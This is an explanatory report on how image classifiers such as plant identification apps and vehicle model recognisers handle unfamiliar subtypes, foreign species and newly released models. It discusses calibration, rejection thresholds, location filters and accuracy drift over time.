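The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of time. Only the object experiment approximates a difference in collection date, and it compares two collections of the same everyday objects. A COCO picture may be newer than a Pascal VOC picture, but the design doesn't ensure that it shows a newer model of bus. A manufacturer therefore can't use the small rise in E99, from 0.22% to 0.55%, to predict how often a model will make confident errors on next year's machines.

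The tasks also had few labels. Two of them had two labels and one had four, whereas a plant recogniser may have tens of thousands, many for closely related species. More labels give a network more ways to be wrong, but it may also spread its probability more widely. The four experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Do newer networks make the same mistakes?

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* and reached the same main result. They do not cite Li and Hoiem, and they say that, to their knowledge, calibration on new subtypes was unexplored. They trained five network designs, the newest from 2022, to name broad categories, and withheld many subtypes of each from training.

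On 25 categories from ImageNet, a network called ResNet-50 correctly named 91.0% of pictures of familiar subtypes and 60.7% of pictures of unfamiliar ones. Its average confidence fell less, from 93.4% to 82.3%, and its ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. The other designs behaved similarly. A vision transformer, a more recent type of network than ResNet-50, had the largest calibration gap on the ImageNet tasks.

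Su and colleagues also used photographs from iNaturalist, a public wildlife-recording platform. They trained ResNet-50 on 3,427 species and tested it on another 3,427, asking only for the order, a broad rank above family. On the new species, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.6%, while its confidence fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. Because the collection includes plants, this test is closer to the case of a foreign plant than any of Li and Hoiem's. But the figures combine plants with animals and fungi, and they don't measure how well the network names species.

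The same researchers compared new subtypes with blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures. They adjusted the damage until it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. On average, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the damaged pictures and 9.9 on the new subtypes. A recogniser's confidence may therefore give less warning of a mistake about an unfamiliar excavator in clear weather than about an excavator in fog.

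The size of the problem varied enormously between categories. The table shows five of the 25 ImageNet categories, with familiar subtypes first and unfamiliar ones second.

| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 27 | 95.7% → 90.0% | 3.1 → 5.1 |
| Fruit | 13 | 92.7% → 71.7% | 2.2 → 11.4 |
| Utensil | 5 | 80.7% → 34.7% | 8.4 → 39.2 |
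| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 2.1 → 80.6 |

Categories with many subtypes in training generally stayed well calibrated. Other differences between the categories could have caused this, so Su and colleagues varied the number of subtypes while keeping the number of pictures per category fixed. Going from one subtype to four narrowed the gap in ECE between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes from 31 to 23 points. For a developer collecting 1,000 photographs of excavators, this favours photographing many models over taking many views of one.

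Nine out of ten unfamiliar wheeled vehicles got the right label, which is encouraging for the recognition of new machines. Still, the error rate more than doubled, from 4.3% to 10%. The comparison with new machines is also imperfect, because the unfamiliar vehicles were types missing from the training list, not types released later, and "wheeled vehicle" is a much broader label than "excavator".

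Temperature scaling again helped only partly, reducing ResNet-50's ECE on unfamiliar subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the collection. Temperatures fitted to familiar pictures were 1.2 to 1.7, but unfamiliar ones needed about 2 to 3. The higher temperatures lowered ECE on unfamiliar subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it to about 10 on familiar ones. This trade-off is worse than the one Li and Hoiem found, although they measured the average penalty instead of ECE.

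Confidence had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the ImageNet categories, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 93% to 78%. No temperature could fully fix this, because dividing a two-label classifier's scores by T doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence, and with more labels it changes the ranking only as a side effect.

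In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, two of which tested new subtypes of known classes. Ensembles of three were also better calibrated than single networks on shifted data here, whatever other correction the researchers used. Temperature scaling worked better when they applied it to each network before averaging, whereas Li and Hoiem had found almost no difference between scaling before and after.

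For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple way to raise the temperature T and so lower the network's confidence. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-back pictures and gave each one a target of equal probability for every label. The textures amounted to about 10% of the held-back set. This improved calibration on shifted data but often worsened it on familiar data. The method did not help ensembles, and on several tasks it made them worse.

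An ensemble can be poorly calibrated even on familiar classes. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports that an ordinary ensemble was well calibrated on most collections but poorly calibrated on Oxford Pets, the source of Li and Hoiem's cats and dogs, despite good accuracy. The short training there may have contributed.

Pretraining also reduces the problem. The ECE gap that Su and colleagues measured fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points when they started from a network already trained on a standard ImageNet list, which did not contain the withheld subtypes. Roschewitz and colleagues found better calibration when they started from much larger pretrained models, but the training collections for those models may have included the withheld subtypes.

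Some recent pretrained networks are underconfident on familiar images, which partly reverses the earlier pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in three designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. They then tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes. ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for these three designs and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for older ones. Like Li and Hoiem's object experiment, this comparison did not deliberately withhold any subtypes.

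Temperature scaling can worsen calibration in such cases. An underconfident network needs a T below 1, which raises its confidence on all pictures, including those where its accuracy has dropped. For EVA, temperature scaling on ordinary ImageNet pictures gave a higher ECE on ImageNet-V2 than no scaling. The benefits of large-scale pretraining may also shrink when a developer adapts a network to a small specialised collection. After Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error as the pictures became more degraded.

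## What happens when a plant recogniser is used outside the region it was trained on?

A plant recogniser can only output the names of plants from the region it was trained on, so it gives those names to foreign plants too. Often none of them is correct, whereas in the experiments on faces, pets and animals, every unfamiliar picture still had a correct label that the model could output.

The 2016 LifeCLEF plant contest tested this case. Its organisers, Goëau and colleagues, concluded that neural networks were fairly robust to unknown classes but that the problem was still open. They wrote their overview in 2016, though a later copy is dated 2025. Pl@ntNet's label set is now much larger than it was at the time of the contest.

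### The 2016 contest

The organisers wanted to track invasive plants. Pl@ntNet's users sent about 2.3 million queries in 2015, but they shared and validated fewer than 3% of them. If software could name the plants in the rest, researchers would have far more records of where invasive plants were spreading.

Entrants trained their systems on 113,205 pictures by 8,960 contributors, covering 1,000 species of trees, herbs and ferns from Western Europe. People had submitted the 8,000 test pictures to the Pl@ntNet app for their own reasons, so the pictures were less tidy than a botanist's collection.

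| Test pictures | Number | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Species among the 1,000 | 4,633 | Known class |
| Houseplants, garden roses, mushrooms, food, artificial plants and other things that botanists labelled by hand | 1,821 | Unknown class |
| Species from outside the Western European flora | 1,546 | Unknown class |

The organisers scored entries by mean average precision. For each species, they ranked all the pictures an entry had given that name by confidence, highest first, and worked out the share of names that were right at each point down the list. Suppose a species has two test pictures, ranked first and third, with a foreign plant between them. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct picture and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. Without the foreign plant it would be 1. The final score is the mean over all the species.

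Eight research groups submitted 29 entries. The table compares the best entry with three pairs of entries in which a team tried its system with and without a way to reject unknown classes.

| Entry | Rejection method | Score without unknowns | Score with unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefield, run 4 | Threshold for each species | 0.827 | 0.742 |
| Sabanci, run 2 | None | 0.807 | 0.736 |
| Sabanci, run 1 | Second network | 0.806 | 0.738 |
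| Floristic, run 1 | None | 0.694 | 0.619 |
| Floristic, run 2 | Threshold for each species | 0.681 | 0.611 |
| QUT, run 3 | None | 0.696 | 0.629 |
| QUT, run 4 | Threshold | 0.378 | 0.367 |

Rejection raised the Turkish team Sabanci's score by 0.002 and lowered the French team Floristic's by 0.008. It lowered the score of QUT, an Australian team, far more. QUT's threshold evidently rejected many correct answers, since the score fell even further when there were no unknown classes to reject.

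Rejection did so little partly because of how the Sabanci team trained its second network. The team used 70,000 plant pictures from the contest and 70,000 pictures from ImageNet, most of which show things other than plants. Such a network can learn to tell a plant from a keyboard, but its training doesn't reward it for rejecting a foreign tree.

The winning team's thresholds rejected hardly any pictures. In *Bluefield (KDE TUT) at LifeCLEF 2016 Plant Identification Task*, Hang, Tatsuma and Aono (2016) report that they based each species' threshold on the lowest raw score among the training pictures that their network had named correctly. They rejected a test picture only if it fell below the threshold of every species, so a foreign plant had to reach only one of 1,000 thresholds to be accepted. The first version of the rule rejected 195 of the 8,000 pictures. The winning version, which had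 lower thresholds, rejected 69. Even if all 69 showed unknown classes, they made up only 2% of the 3,367 pictures that the rule was meant to reject.

Hang and colleagues won the contest with a simpler idea. Users often take several pictures of one plant, so the team added up the scores for pictures from the same observation. This raised their result from 0.611 to 0.742.

### Were the networks robust?

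The best entry lost about a tenth of its score when 42% of the pictures showed unknown classes, and the others lost similar amounts. Goëau and colleagues therefore called the networks "naturally quite robust" and suggested that pre-training on ImageNet had taught them a wide enough range of visual patterns.

This explanation doesn't fit the winner, because Hang and colleagues trained their network from scratch on the contest's pictures alone. Another team, UM, entered the same type of network with and without ImageNet pre-training. Unknown classes lowered the pre-trained version's score by 0.073 and the other's by 0.071.

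The unknown classes were also easier to reject than those a traveller would meet. A recogniser can give a low score to a plate of food even if it is poor at telling plant species apart. The organisers picked the 1,546 foreign pictures from species outside the Western European flora, and they write that this left out species potentially very similar to the 1,000 known ones. This choice also left out European species missing from the list, which are the unknown plants a walker in France is most likely to photograph. Many of them have close relatives among the known classes.

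Mean average precision also depends only on the order of the pictures. If a network identifies a foreign tree as a European ash with 95% confidence, its mean average precision doesn't suffer as long as every real ash gets 96%. A person who photographs the foreign tree still sees 95%. The contest therefore doesn't measure how often networks make confident errors, and "robust" means only that the known plants mostly ranked above the unknown ones.

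### Why the score fell below 0.45

The organisers removed pictures of known plants from the test until they made up only 25% of it. No entry then scored above 0.45, whereas the best entry scored 0.83 when every picture showed a known class.

Part of this fall would occur with any classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose the list for one species holds 12 correct pictures and 3 wrong ones. If the organisers remove 9 of the correct ones, half of the list is wrong, although the network has given every remaining picture the same name and confidence as before. The remaining test was also very small, with roughly 1,100 pictures of known species to cover 1,000 species. The experiment therefore shows what results a biologist would get in a place where most plants are not among the species the networks were trained on, but it doesn't show that the networks became worse at recognising plants.

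A Belgian team rejected pictures when its networks' confidence fell below a threshold, and the best of the three thresholds it tried depended on the share of unknown classes. In the official test, the lowest (0.15) scored 0.703 and the highest (0.25) scored 0.669, but the highest did better when there were many unknown classes. To choose a threshold, a developer would have to know how many unlisted plants users will photograph, and that number differs between Lyon and Nairobi.

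Goëau and colleagues judged that if international databases included automatically identified plants, the proportion of wrong names would be too high for biologists to accept. Pl@ntNet now sends such records to one of these databases, under conditions that create other problems.

LifeCLEF's plant task has changed too. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2025* (Martellucci, Goëau and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that asked entrants to find all the species in a photograph of a small plot of vegetation, typically half a metre or a metre across. This task is harder in other ways, but it does not repeat the 2016 test with modern networks.

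### How a species gets onto the list

The simplest way to deal with foreign plants is to add them to the label set, and plant apps have done this on a large scale. Pl@ntNet covers 85,000 species, 85 times as many as the contest did. If a European tourist photographs a common American tree, the correct species is now quite likely to be among the labels.

Pl@ntNet covers almost 100% of the European flora but only "a few tens of percent" in tropical countries, according to This Life Mag's *Introducing a new citizen science nature app* (2026). Many tropical plants grow on other plants high in the canopy, where few people can photograph them, and surveys there cost more. People mostly photograph common plants, which a recogniser is more likely to cover, so the share of photos showing species it doesn't cover is probably smaller than the share of species it doesn't cover. Even so, a recogniser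 that works in Montpellier can't be expected to work as well in Cameroon.

iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* sets the minimum for adding a species to the model at 100 photographs from 60 observations. Training uses at most five photographs from any one observation. The photographs can come from anywhere, so a plant that is common in Japan can be in the label set before it reaches Europe. The model included about 80,000 species in September 2023. By April 2025 it included 100,000 groups of organisms, according to a thread on the iNaturalist Forum. These totals include animals and fungi.

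Frequent retraining doesn't make a plant recogniser quick to adapt to a new region. Pl@ntNet replaces its model about every two months, according to *Single-species identification*, a page for programmers. Before each replacement, its developers check that neither accuracy nor the number of species has fallen. Adapting the service to a new territory takes several months to years, according to Pl@ntNet's *FAQ*, which asks prospective partners for a complete list of the territory's plants and a large volume of pictures.

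### How location changes the answer

When a label set covers the whole world, most of its species are unlikely to be found in any one place, so both platforms use location to narrow the choice.

Pl@ntNet can limit its answers to the species on a regional list, which it calls a flora. In an example from Pl@ntNet's *Taxonomy related routes*, the world flora has 73,591 species and the flora of southwestern Europe has 7,248, so choosing the regional list removes nine out of ten possible answers. Bourel and colleagues report that, on photographs of Swiss plants, switching from the world flora to the Central European one raised the share of correct first answers only from 86.4% to 87.9%. Presumably most of the remaining mistakes are between plants that both grow in the region.

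iNaturalist uses a second neural network, the Geomodel, which takes a location and estimates how likely each species is to occur there. It learns this from users' observations and a map of elevation. The platform then uses these estimates to weight the scores from the image. In its own evaluation, location raised the share of correct first answers from 75% to 87%. The gain covers all kinds of organisms and comes from a different set of pictures, so it is not comparable with the Swiss figures. Switzerland's own tool, FlorID, also accepts the date of the observation, according to WSL, the research institute that helped to develop it.

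These averages come mostly from species growing where people expect them. An invasive plant that has just arrived is by definition somewhere unexpected.

Suppose someone photographs giant hogweed, an invasive plant whose sap can burn the skin, in a district where nobody has recorded it. Common hogweed is widespread there. The image network gives giant hogweed the highest probability, but the system then multiplies the network's probabilities by location scores and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in the table are invented.

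| Species | Probability from the image | Location score | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant hogweed | 60% | 0.02 | 4.8% |
| Common hogweed | 30% | 0.80 | 95.2% |
| A hogweed known only from Central Asia | 10% | 0.001 | Less than 0.1% |

The location scores worked as the developers intended on the Central Asian species, which was never a plausible answer, but they also turned a correct identification into a confident error. Giant hogweed's location score is 40 times lower than its rival's, so a better image network would correct the error only if it gave giant hogweed a much higher image score.

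A strict filter can hide the correct species entirely. By default, iNaturalist shows only the visually similar species that its Geomodel expects nearby, as long as there is at least one, according to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*. Common hogweed is expected nearby, so the app would hide giant hogweed if the Geomodel did not expect it too. If no similar species were expected nearby, the app would show them all, and giant hogweed could appear at the top. The filter is therefore most likely to hide a newly arrived species when it has a local look-alike, which is also when an amateur is least likely to notice the mistake.

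The invader has been a known class all along. The filter makes it an unknown one for the person holding the phone.

iNaturalist measured how often its filter keeps the right answer and got 94 times in 100. It doesn't give a separate figure for newly arrived species, for which the loss must be higher if the Geomodel has seen no records of them nearby. The maps can also be wrong about plants that have not moved at all. A user of the site complained that the Geomodel expected *Protea denticulata*, a South African shrub, in places where it doesn't grow and missed the place where it does.

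Both platforms' filters account for introduced plants better than the hogweed example might suggest. An iNaturalist staff member explained below the announcement that the Geomodel's training data include cultivated plants, so a garden shrub that escapes into nearby woods may already be on the map. Pl@ntNet builds its regional lists from a botanical checklist kept by Kew Gardens (Pl@ntNet, *Kew / TDWG floras*, 2023). These lists include some non-native plants, such as the Nordmann fir, a Christmas tree from the Caucasus that is on the list for southwestern Europe. But a list drawn from the 27 October 2022 version of the checklist, which Pl@ntNet has cited on its site, could not include a plant that botanists first found in the region in 2024.

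Pl@ntNet also offers a worldwide list of 1,087 invasive plants. It would help a park ranger looking for invasive species, but a hiker who doesn't suspect that a plant is foreign has no reason to select it.

### Which records reach the databases

Pl@ntNet publishes plant records through GBIF, an international database that ecologists use to map where species occur. One collection contains observations that no person has checked. Pl@ntNet adds an observation to it if the classifier's confidence is above 0.9 and the species is on the most trusted checklist for the country.

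The checklist test removes absurd answers, but it works badly for the first arrivals of an invasive plant. If the classifier correctly names giant hogweed with 97% confidence in a country whose checklist omits it, the record fails. But a foreign species that isn't in the classifier's label set can pass if the classifier calls it "common hogweed" with 95% confidence, because the test checks only whether the name is on the checklist. According to Pl@ntNet, observations that users have shared and identified also need a matching checklist entry, so a newcomer's record fails even when people agree on the identification.

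An unexpected location can be treated as a reason to check an identification rather than reject it. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* describes search options that let volunteers find observations outside a species' expected range and sort them by how unusual they are. Most of these unusual records are mistakes. When iNaturalist sent a dragonfly expert the 223 most unusual records, 197 were misidentified. The other 26 were correct, and some extended a species' known range. A hard filter would have discarded the correct records too, whereas an expert could separate them from the mistakes in an afternoon or two.

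This seems clearly the better use of location for detecting invasive plants, but it depends on the plant having been entered under the right name. An unusual record of giant hogweed will attract an expert's attention, but if the plant was entered as common hogweed, the record will look ordinary.

### What the user sees when the answer is uncertain

In an example from Pl@ntNet's documentation on single-species identification, *Ajuga genevensis*, the blue bugle, gets a confidence score of 0.907 and *Ajuga orientalis* gets 0.059. The user can see that there is a second candidate from the same genus.

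The service also rejects pictures, but only those it classifies as something other than a plant, such as a landscape or a person. A foreign orchid passes this check because it is a plant. Sabanci's second network in 2016 used a similar rule and had the same gap.

Pl@ntNet now displays the most likely genus when the species results are uncertain, and contributors can mark an identification as doubtful, according to its *Release notes*. For an oak species missing from the classifier's list, the genus will appear only if the classifier spreads its probability over several oaks. If it gives one of them 98%, the species result looks certain and the user has no reason to settle for the genus.

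Programmers who use the service have to set their own rejection threshold. Bourel and colleagues recommend a high one, such as 0.8, for strict inventories and a lower one, such as 0.5, for exploratory work. When they identified the flowers in photographs of a wasp, only 708 of the 1,633 pictures with a flower scored above even the lower threshold. They don't report how often plants outside the 85,000 exceed either threshold, which a user in a poorly covered country would need to know.

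Developers can also lower the risk by telling users what an app doesn't cover. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* warns that suggestions are most accurate in areas with many users and that the species in a photograph may not be among the possible answers. But the warning is on a help page, and most people who want to identify a plant will never read it.

### Measured errors on invasive and foreign plants

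The 2016 contest included a separate score for invasive plants, based on 366 test pictures of the 26 potentially invasive species that were among the 1,000 known ones. Bluefield's winning entry scored 0.717 on these species, compared with 0.742 on all species. Adding a second network helped Sabanci more here than in the main test, raising its score from 0.683 to 0.704. Each invasive species had a correct label available to the models and thousands of European photographers around to supply pictures, so the scores don't show how well the models would recognise an invader that has just arrived.

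Monitoring projects face a similar restriction. In Denmark, researchers used Pl@ntNet's service to look for six invasive kinds of plant in 14,808 photographs taken from vehicles. Bourel and colleagues call the tests conclusive but don't repeat the error rates. Surveys like this one look for invasive plants chosen in advance, which suits a roads authority deciding where to mow, but they are a poor way to discover invasive plants that aren't on the list.

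The best plant apps score well on average when tested on broader sets of plants. *Application and pitfalls of the use of plant ID apps* (2025) reports that the best apps, including Flora Incognita and Pl@ntNet, identified 80% to 90% of the tested plants to the correct species. That range doesn't separate native plants from introduced ones, or harmless plants from poisonous ones. A high average is little use to a forager if the errors include hemlock. The paper recommends that apps indicate their confidence and minimise wrong identifications, even between similar species.

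Pl@ntNet's own evaluation comes closest to a geographic comparison. With the world flora, the first answer was right for 86.4% of the Swiss pictures but only 72.1% of a worldwide collection from iNaturalist. Bourel and colleagues attribute the lower figure to image size, since the worldwide pictures averaged 500 × 350 pixels and the service needs at least 800 × 800. That may well be the main cause, but Switzerland is also among the best-photographed places on Earth, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Shrinking the Swiss pictures to 500 × 350 pixels and retesting them would largely separate them.

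## What happens when vehicles and machines are released after the model was trained?

A recogniser of car models starts to go out of date as soon as its developers stop collecting pictures, because manufacturers keep releasing cars that did not exist to be photographed before then. A plant missing from a label set, by contrast, usually existed while the developers were working, so in principle they could have photographed it.

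VMMRdb, the Vehicle Make and Model Recognition Dataset, is one of the larger collections, with 291,752 pictures in 9,170 classes. But Li, Malagavalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* that it ends with the 2016 model year. A classifier limited to the dataset's classes has no correct label for a vehicle model that first went on sale in 2020.

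### Which labels still fit a new car

Manufacturers release new models, restyle old ones, and sometimes start new brands. How much of a label set remains usable depends on which of these happened.

| New car | "Car" | Make | Model | Model and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled version of a listed model | Fits | Fits | Fits | No label |
| New model from a listed maker | Fits | Fits | No label | No label |
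| First car from a new maker | Fits | No label | No label | No label |

In CompCars, a research collection, the web pictures have labels for make, model and year, while the surveillance pictures have labels only for the model.

How quickly a classifier becomes outdated depends on how quickly drivers replace their cars. Li and colleagues cite an average life of roughly 16 years for passenger vehicles in the United States. If every car lasted exactly that long and dealers sold the same number each year, then ten years after the newest training pictures, 10/16 of the cars on the road, or 62.5%, would belong to later model years. A classifier that identified the model and year of 95% of the older cars correctly would then be right about 36% of the time overall. If it named only makes, and 2% of cars came from makers missing from its list, it could still reach 93%, provided it recognised the listed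 makers' new designs as well as their old ones.

A research collection cannot contain cars released after it was published, so its publication date roughly indicates its age. The table lists some of the collections that Lima, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, including their own, UFPR-VeSV.

| Collection | Published | Pictures | Models |
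|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars-196 | 2013 | 16,185 | 196 |
| CompCars, surveillance part | 2015 | 44,481 | 281 |
| MPF-Cars | 2020 | 335,011 | 2,019 |
| BRCars | 2021 | 300,325 | 427 |
| UFPR-VeSV | 2026 | 24,945 | 136 |

Even a recent dataset may not let researchers test whether a model becomes less accurate as new vehicles are released. The images in UFPR-VeSV come from police cameras in the Brazilian state of Paraná but have no timestamps, so researchers cannot train a model on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones.

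Scores on such collections can also be too high even before any new cars are released. Buzzelli and Segantin found that networks named the make, model and year of cars in CompCars with more than 90% accuracy. They judged that the original split between training and test pictures was biased, and made a new split that better represented real use. Their baseline model reached 61% accuracy on the new test set.

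### When only sales photographs exist

A new car usually appears in advertisements before many traffic cameras have recorded it. Developers can therefore add a label for it early, but they have to train on advertising pictures rather than traffic-camera pictures. Wolf tested this situation in *A Baseline for Cross-Domain Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, which mentions both how often manufacturers release new car models and the privacy rules that make surveillance pictures hard to get.

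Wolf used the 181 car models that appear in both the web photographs and the surveillance pictures of CompCars. The network trained on both kinds of image for 90% of the car models and on web photographs alone for the other 10%. Wolf then tested it on surveillance pictures of all 181, and repeated the experiment with three random choices of the 10%.

The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most pictures of a car model and is usually right when it gives that model's name. An ordinary softmax classifier scored 95.4 on car models it was trained on with pictures from both kinds of camera, and 43.0 on those it was trained on with web pictures only. The correct label was available for every car, so the low score reflects the change of viewpoint and camera. If a developer adds next year's cars using sales photographs, the classifier will be able to name them but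 may still get them wrong.

Wolf's best remedy for the softmax classifier, domain adversarial training, raised its score from 43.0 to 67.7. In this method, a second, small network is trained to predict from the main network's embedding whether a picture came from the web or from a surveillance camera. The main network is trained to make that prediction fail, so it has to rely on the car itself. The 67.7 may overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Wolf decided when to stop training by checking the score on surveillance pictures of the 10%. A developer would not have such pictures for a car that has just gone on sale.

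### Rejecting the models that have no label

A classifier will have no label for many cars. Wolf, Loran and Beyerer (2024), in *Knowledge-Distillation-Based Label Smoothing for Fine-Grained Open-Set Vehicle Recognition*, argue that most research on recognising car models ignores this problem. Any vehicle can appear on a police camera, and there are too many car models on the market for a classifier to learn them all. Their test therefore included unknown car models, which the system was supposed to reject.

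They found that label smoothing mattered for rejection. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct label and zero for the rest. Label smoothing lowers the target to, say, 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other labels. Equal shares are crude, since a small hatchback is much easier to confuse with another small hatchback than with a van. Wolf and colleagues used knowledge distillation to account for such similarities. They report that this made the system better at both naming known models and rejecting unknown ones.

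Lima and colleagues report that the test used the surveillance part of CompCars. That collection dates from 2015, so every "unknown" car in the 2024 experiment had been around for about nine years. The experiment shows how a network treats car models that researchers left out of training. Those are a reasonable stand-in for new models only if car design has not changed much in the meantime.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) gives more recent figures for withheld car classes. It used a standard classifier's confidence to measure how familiar each car was. The AUROC, the chance that a random known car scores higher than a random unknown one, was 87.5% for an easy set of unknown cars and 79.5% for a hard set. In the hard set, the unknown car therefore scores higher in about one pair out of five. The paper's own variant of label smoothing did not help with cars. The AUROC with it was 88.1% on the easy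 set and 78.7% on the hard one, compared with 88.5% and 78.7% for the same type of network without it.

Another approach is to stop classifying from a fixed list of vehicles. *Vehicle Attribute Recognition by Appearance* (2020) calls conventional classification "doomed to fail on unseen car models" and instead compares each picture with a gallery of examples. Developers can add new cars to the gallery without retraining the model. *Veri-Car* (2024) also treats identification as retrieval in an open world, where cars absent from the training data can appear.

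### Does comparing pictures avoid the problem?

Comparing embeddings removes the need for a label, but the embeddings still come from a network trained on older vehicles. Studies of vehicle re-identification test how much this matters. A re-identification system takes a picture of one vehicle and ranks a gallery of images by similarity to find other pictures of the same vehicle, perhaps from a camera further down the road. It doesn't have to name a make or model, so a correct answer exists even for a new kind of vehicle.

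*Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each of the two most common datasets, VeRI-Wild and VeRi776, at least 90% of the test vehicles had the same type, colour and model as several training vehicles. A network could therefore do well on these tests by memorising the training vehicles, without learning to compare unfamiliar ones.

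The researchers therefore divided the vehicles by body type. They trained three leading methods, TransReID, ClipReid and RotTrans, on saloons, people carriers, vans, SUVs and estate cars. They kept hatchbacks, buses, trucks, pick-ups and a category of "others" for testing. Each search started from a front view of a vehicle, and the gallery held four pictures of that vehicle among pictures of others.

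The score was mean average precision, as in the 2016 plant contest, but computed for each search instead of each species. The table gives the range of scores across the three methods, first for body types seen in training and then for new ones.

| Gallery pictures | VeRI-Wild | VeRi776 |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear views | 98.6–99.1% → 65.7–70.0% | 90.4–91.3% → 57.2–60.2% |
| Front views only | 99.1–99.8% → 79.6–84.2% | 93.1–94.9% → 66.5–69.4% |
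| Rear views only | 96.9–97.9% → 50.2–56.6% | 88.9–91.6% → 44.5–46.6% |

With mixed views, every method lost between 29 and 33 percentage points on new body types. The loss was smaller when the system compared fronts with fronts, where it can use details such as stickers, scratches and logos. It was largest when the system had to match a front with a rear, because the two pictures have little in common except colour and general shape. To match them, the network must have learned what the rear of that kind of vehicle tends to look like, and it had apparently done so for saloons but not for trucks.

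Part of the loss may occur because trucks are harder to match, even for a network trained on them. From the front, it can be impossible to tell whether a truck is carrying cargo, which may be its most obvious feature from behind. Ben Mabrouk and colleagues did not train a second set of networks on the withheld types, so we can't tell from their figures how well the methods would have done with that training.

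The withheld types were not new on the market. A saloon released next year will be more like the saloons in the training data than a bus is, so the networks would probably lose less accuracy on it. Vehicles with unusual shapes, such as a new kind of delivery van, may be closer to the case the researchers tested.

Scores also fell when the methods were trained on one dataset and tested on another, even though the vehicles looked similar. Methods trained on VeRI-Wild scored 63% to 64% on VeRi776, while the same methods scored 80% to 84% when trained on VeRi776 itself. Some of the difference is because the transferred versions lacked information about viewpoint and camera. In practice, new vehicles and new cameras may well appear at the same time.

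### New drivers and new car models

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VTT*, compared unfamiliar car models with unfamiliar drivers. Their networks classified cars from one-minute recordings of their movements and controls rather than from images. The recordings included speed, steering angle and whether the driver was pressing a pedal. The networks had to identify which of three size classes a car belonged to and whether it ran on a battery or a combustion engine. The data covered 9,062 drives in 174 car models.

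In one test, the networks' training data included the car models but not the drivers. In the other, it did not include the car models. The table shows the results for one of the networks, a bi-GRU, which processes each recording forwards and backwards. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes, calculated after the researchers combined the recordings from each drive.

| Task | New drivers, familiar models | New car models |
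|---|---|---|
| Size (three classes) | 78.1 | 62.9 |
| Battery or combustion | 96.5 | 89.0 |

The unfamiliar models are novel subtypes, because every car has a correct size and engine type. The network still did considerably worse on them, especially at judging size. The gap of 15 points only approximates the effect of a new model, because the two tests used different drives and different numbers of models. With 41 models in the size test, the 95% interval for the score of 62.9 runs from 48.9 to 72.4.

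The errors varied by vehicle model. Some models, including the Audi Q5 and the Nissan Altima, were misclassified on every drive. Both are just large enough for the middle size class, and one network usually classified them as small. Others, such as the GMC Yukon and the Ford Ranger, were classified correctly on at least 95% of drives. Using 32 one-minute recordings per drive instead of one raised the size score only from 52.6 to 54.9.

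If image recognisers behave in the same way, their average accuracy will be a poor guide for the owner of any one car. A recogniser that gets 90% of new models right overall may get one popular model wrong every time, even if the owner takes a second photograph.

Wang and colleagues also show how a developer can miss the problem. One of their systems scored 79.1 for size on validation data that mostly contained familiar models, but 64.3 on unfamiliar ones. The baseline networks also seemed to improve for 16 to 22 passes through the training data when the validation data included familiar models, but their best result on models absent from training came after about four.

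Better training closed some of the gap. The researchers weighted car models more equally and trained the network to estimate related quantities, such as the car's footprint and mass. For new car models, these and other changes raised the size score from 62.9 to 67.1 and the engine score from 89.0 to 92.6. On public recordings from 4,061 other drivers, the system correctly identified the kind of engine for 86 of 88 car models, many of them familiar from training, but its size accuracy was still only 63.2%. The effect of a new car model on a recogniser thus depends partly on which property is being identified. A battery car slows down in a characteristic way whatever its make or model, while size classes are separated by such narrow margins that a new model can easily fall close to a border.

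### How accuracy falls as pictures get older

Unlike these experiments, *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tracks how well recognisers perform over time. It uses 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the networks had to label as male or female. The researchers trained a network on all the portraits up to a cut-off year, tested it on later ones, and repeated this for many cut-off years.

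The two larger convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, reached about 93% accuracy on portraits from the period they had trained up to, but averaged about 79% on later years. A much simpler network lost only 7 points, but it started from 69%. Nine networks that other developers had trained on large image collections lost between 8 and 10 points when Holzinger and Colletti kept them unchanged and trained only a final layer. These networks had probably been trained on many modern photographs, so the later decades may not have been entirely new to them.

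Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the features each network uses. Convolutional networks are good at finding small details that separate the two labels in a given period, but those details go out of fashion. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later, and that developers should consider how long they will wait before retraining.

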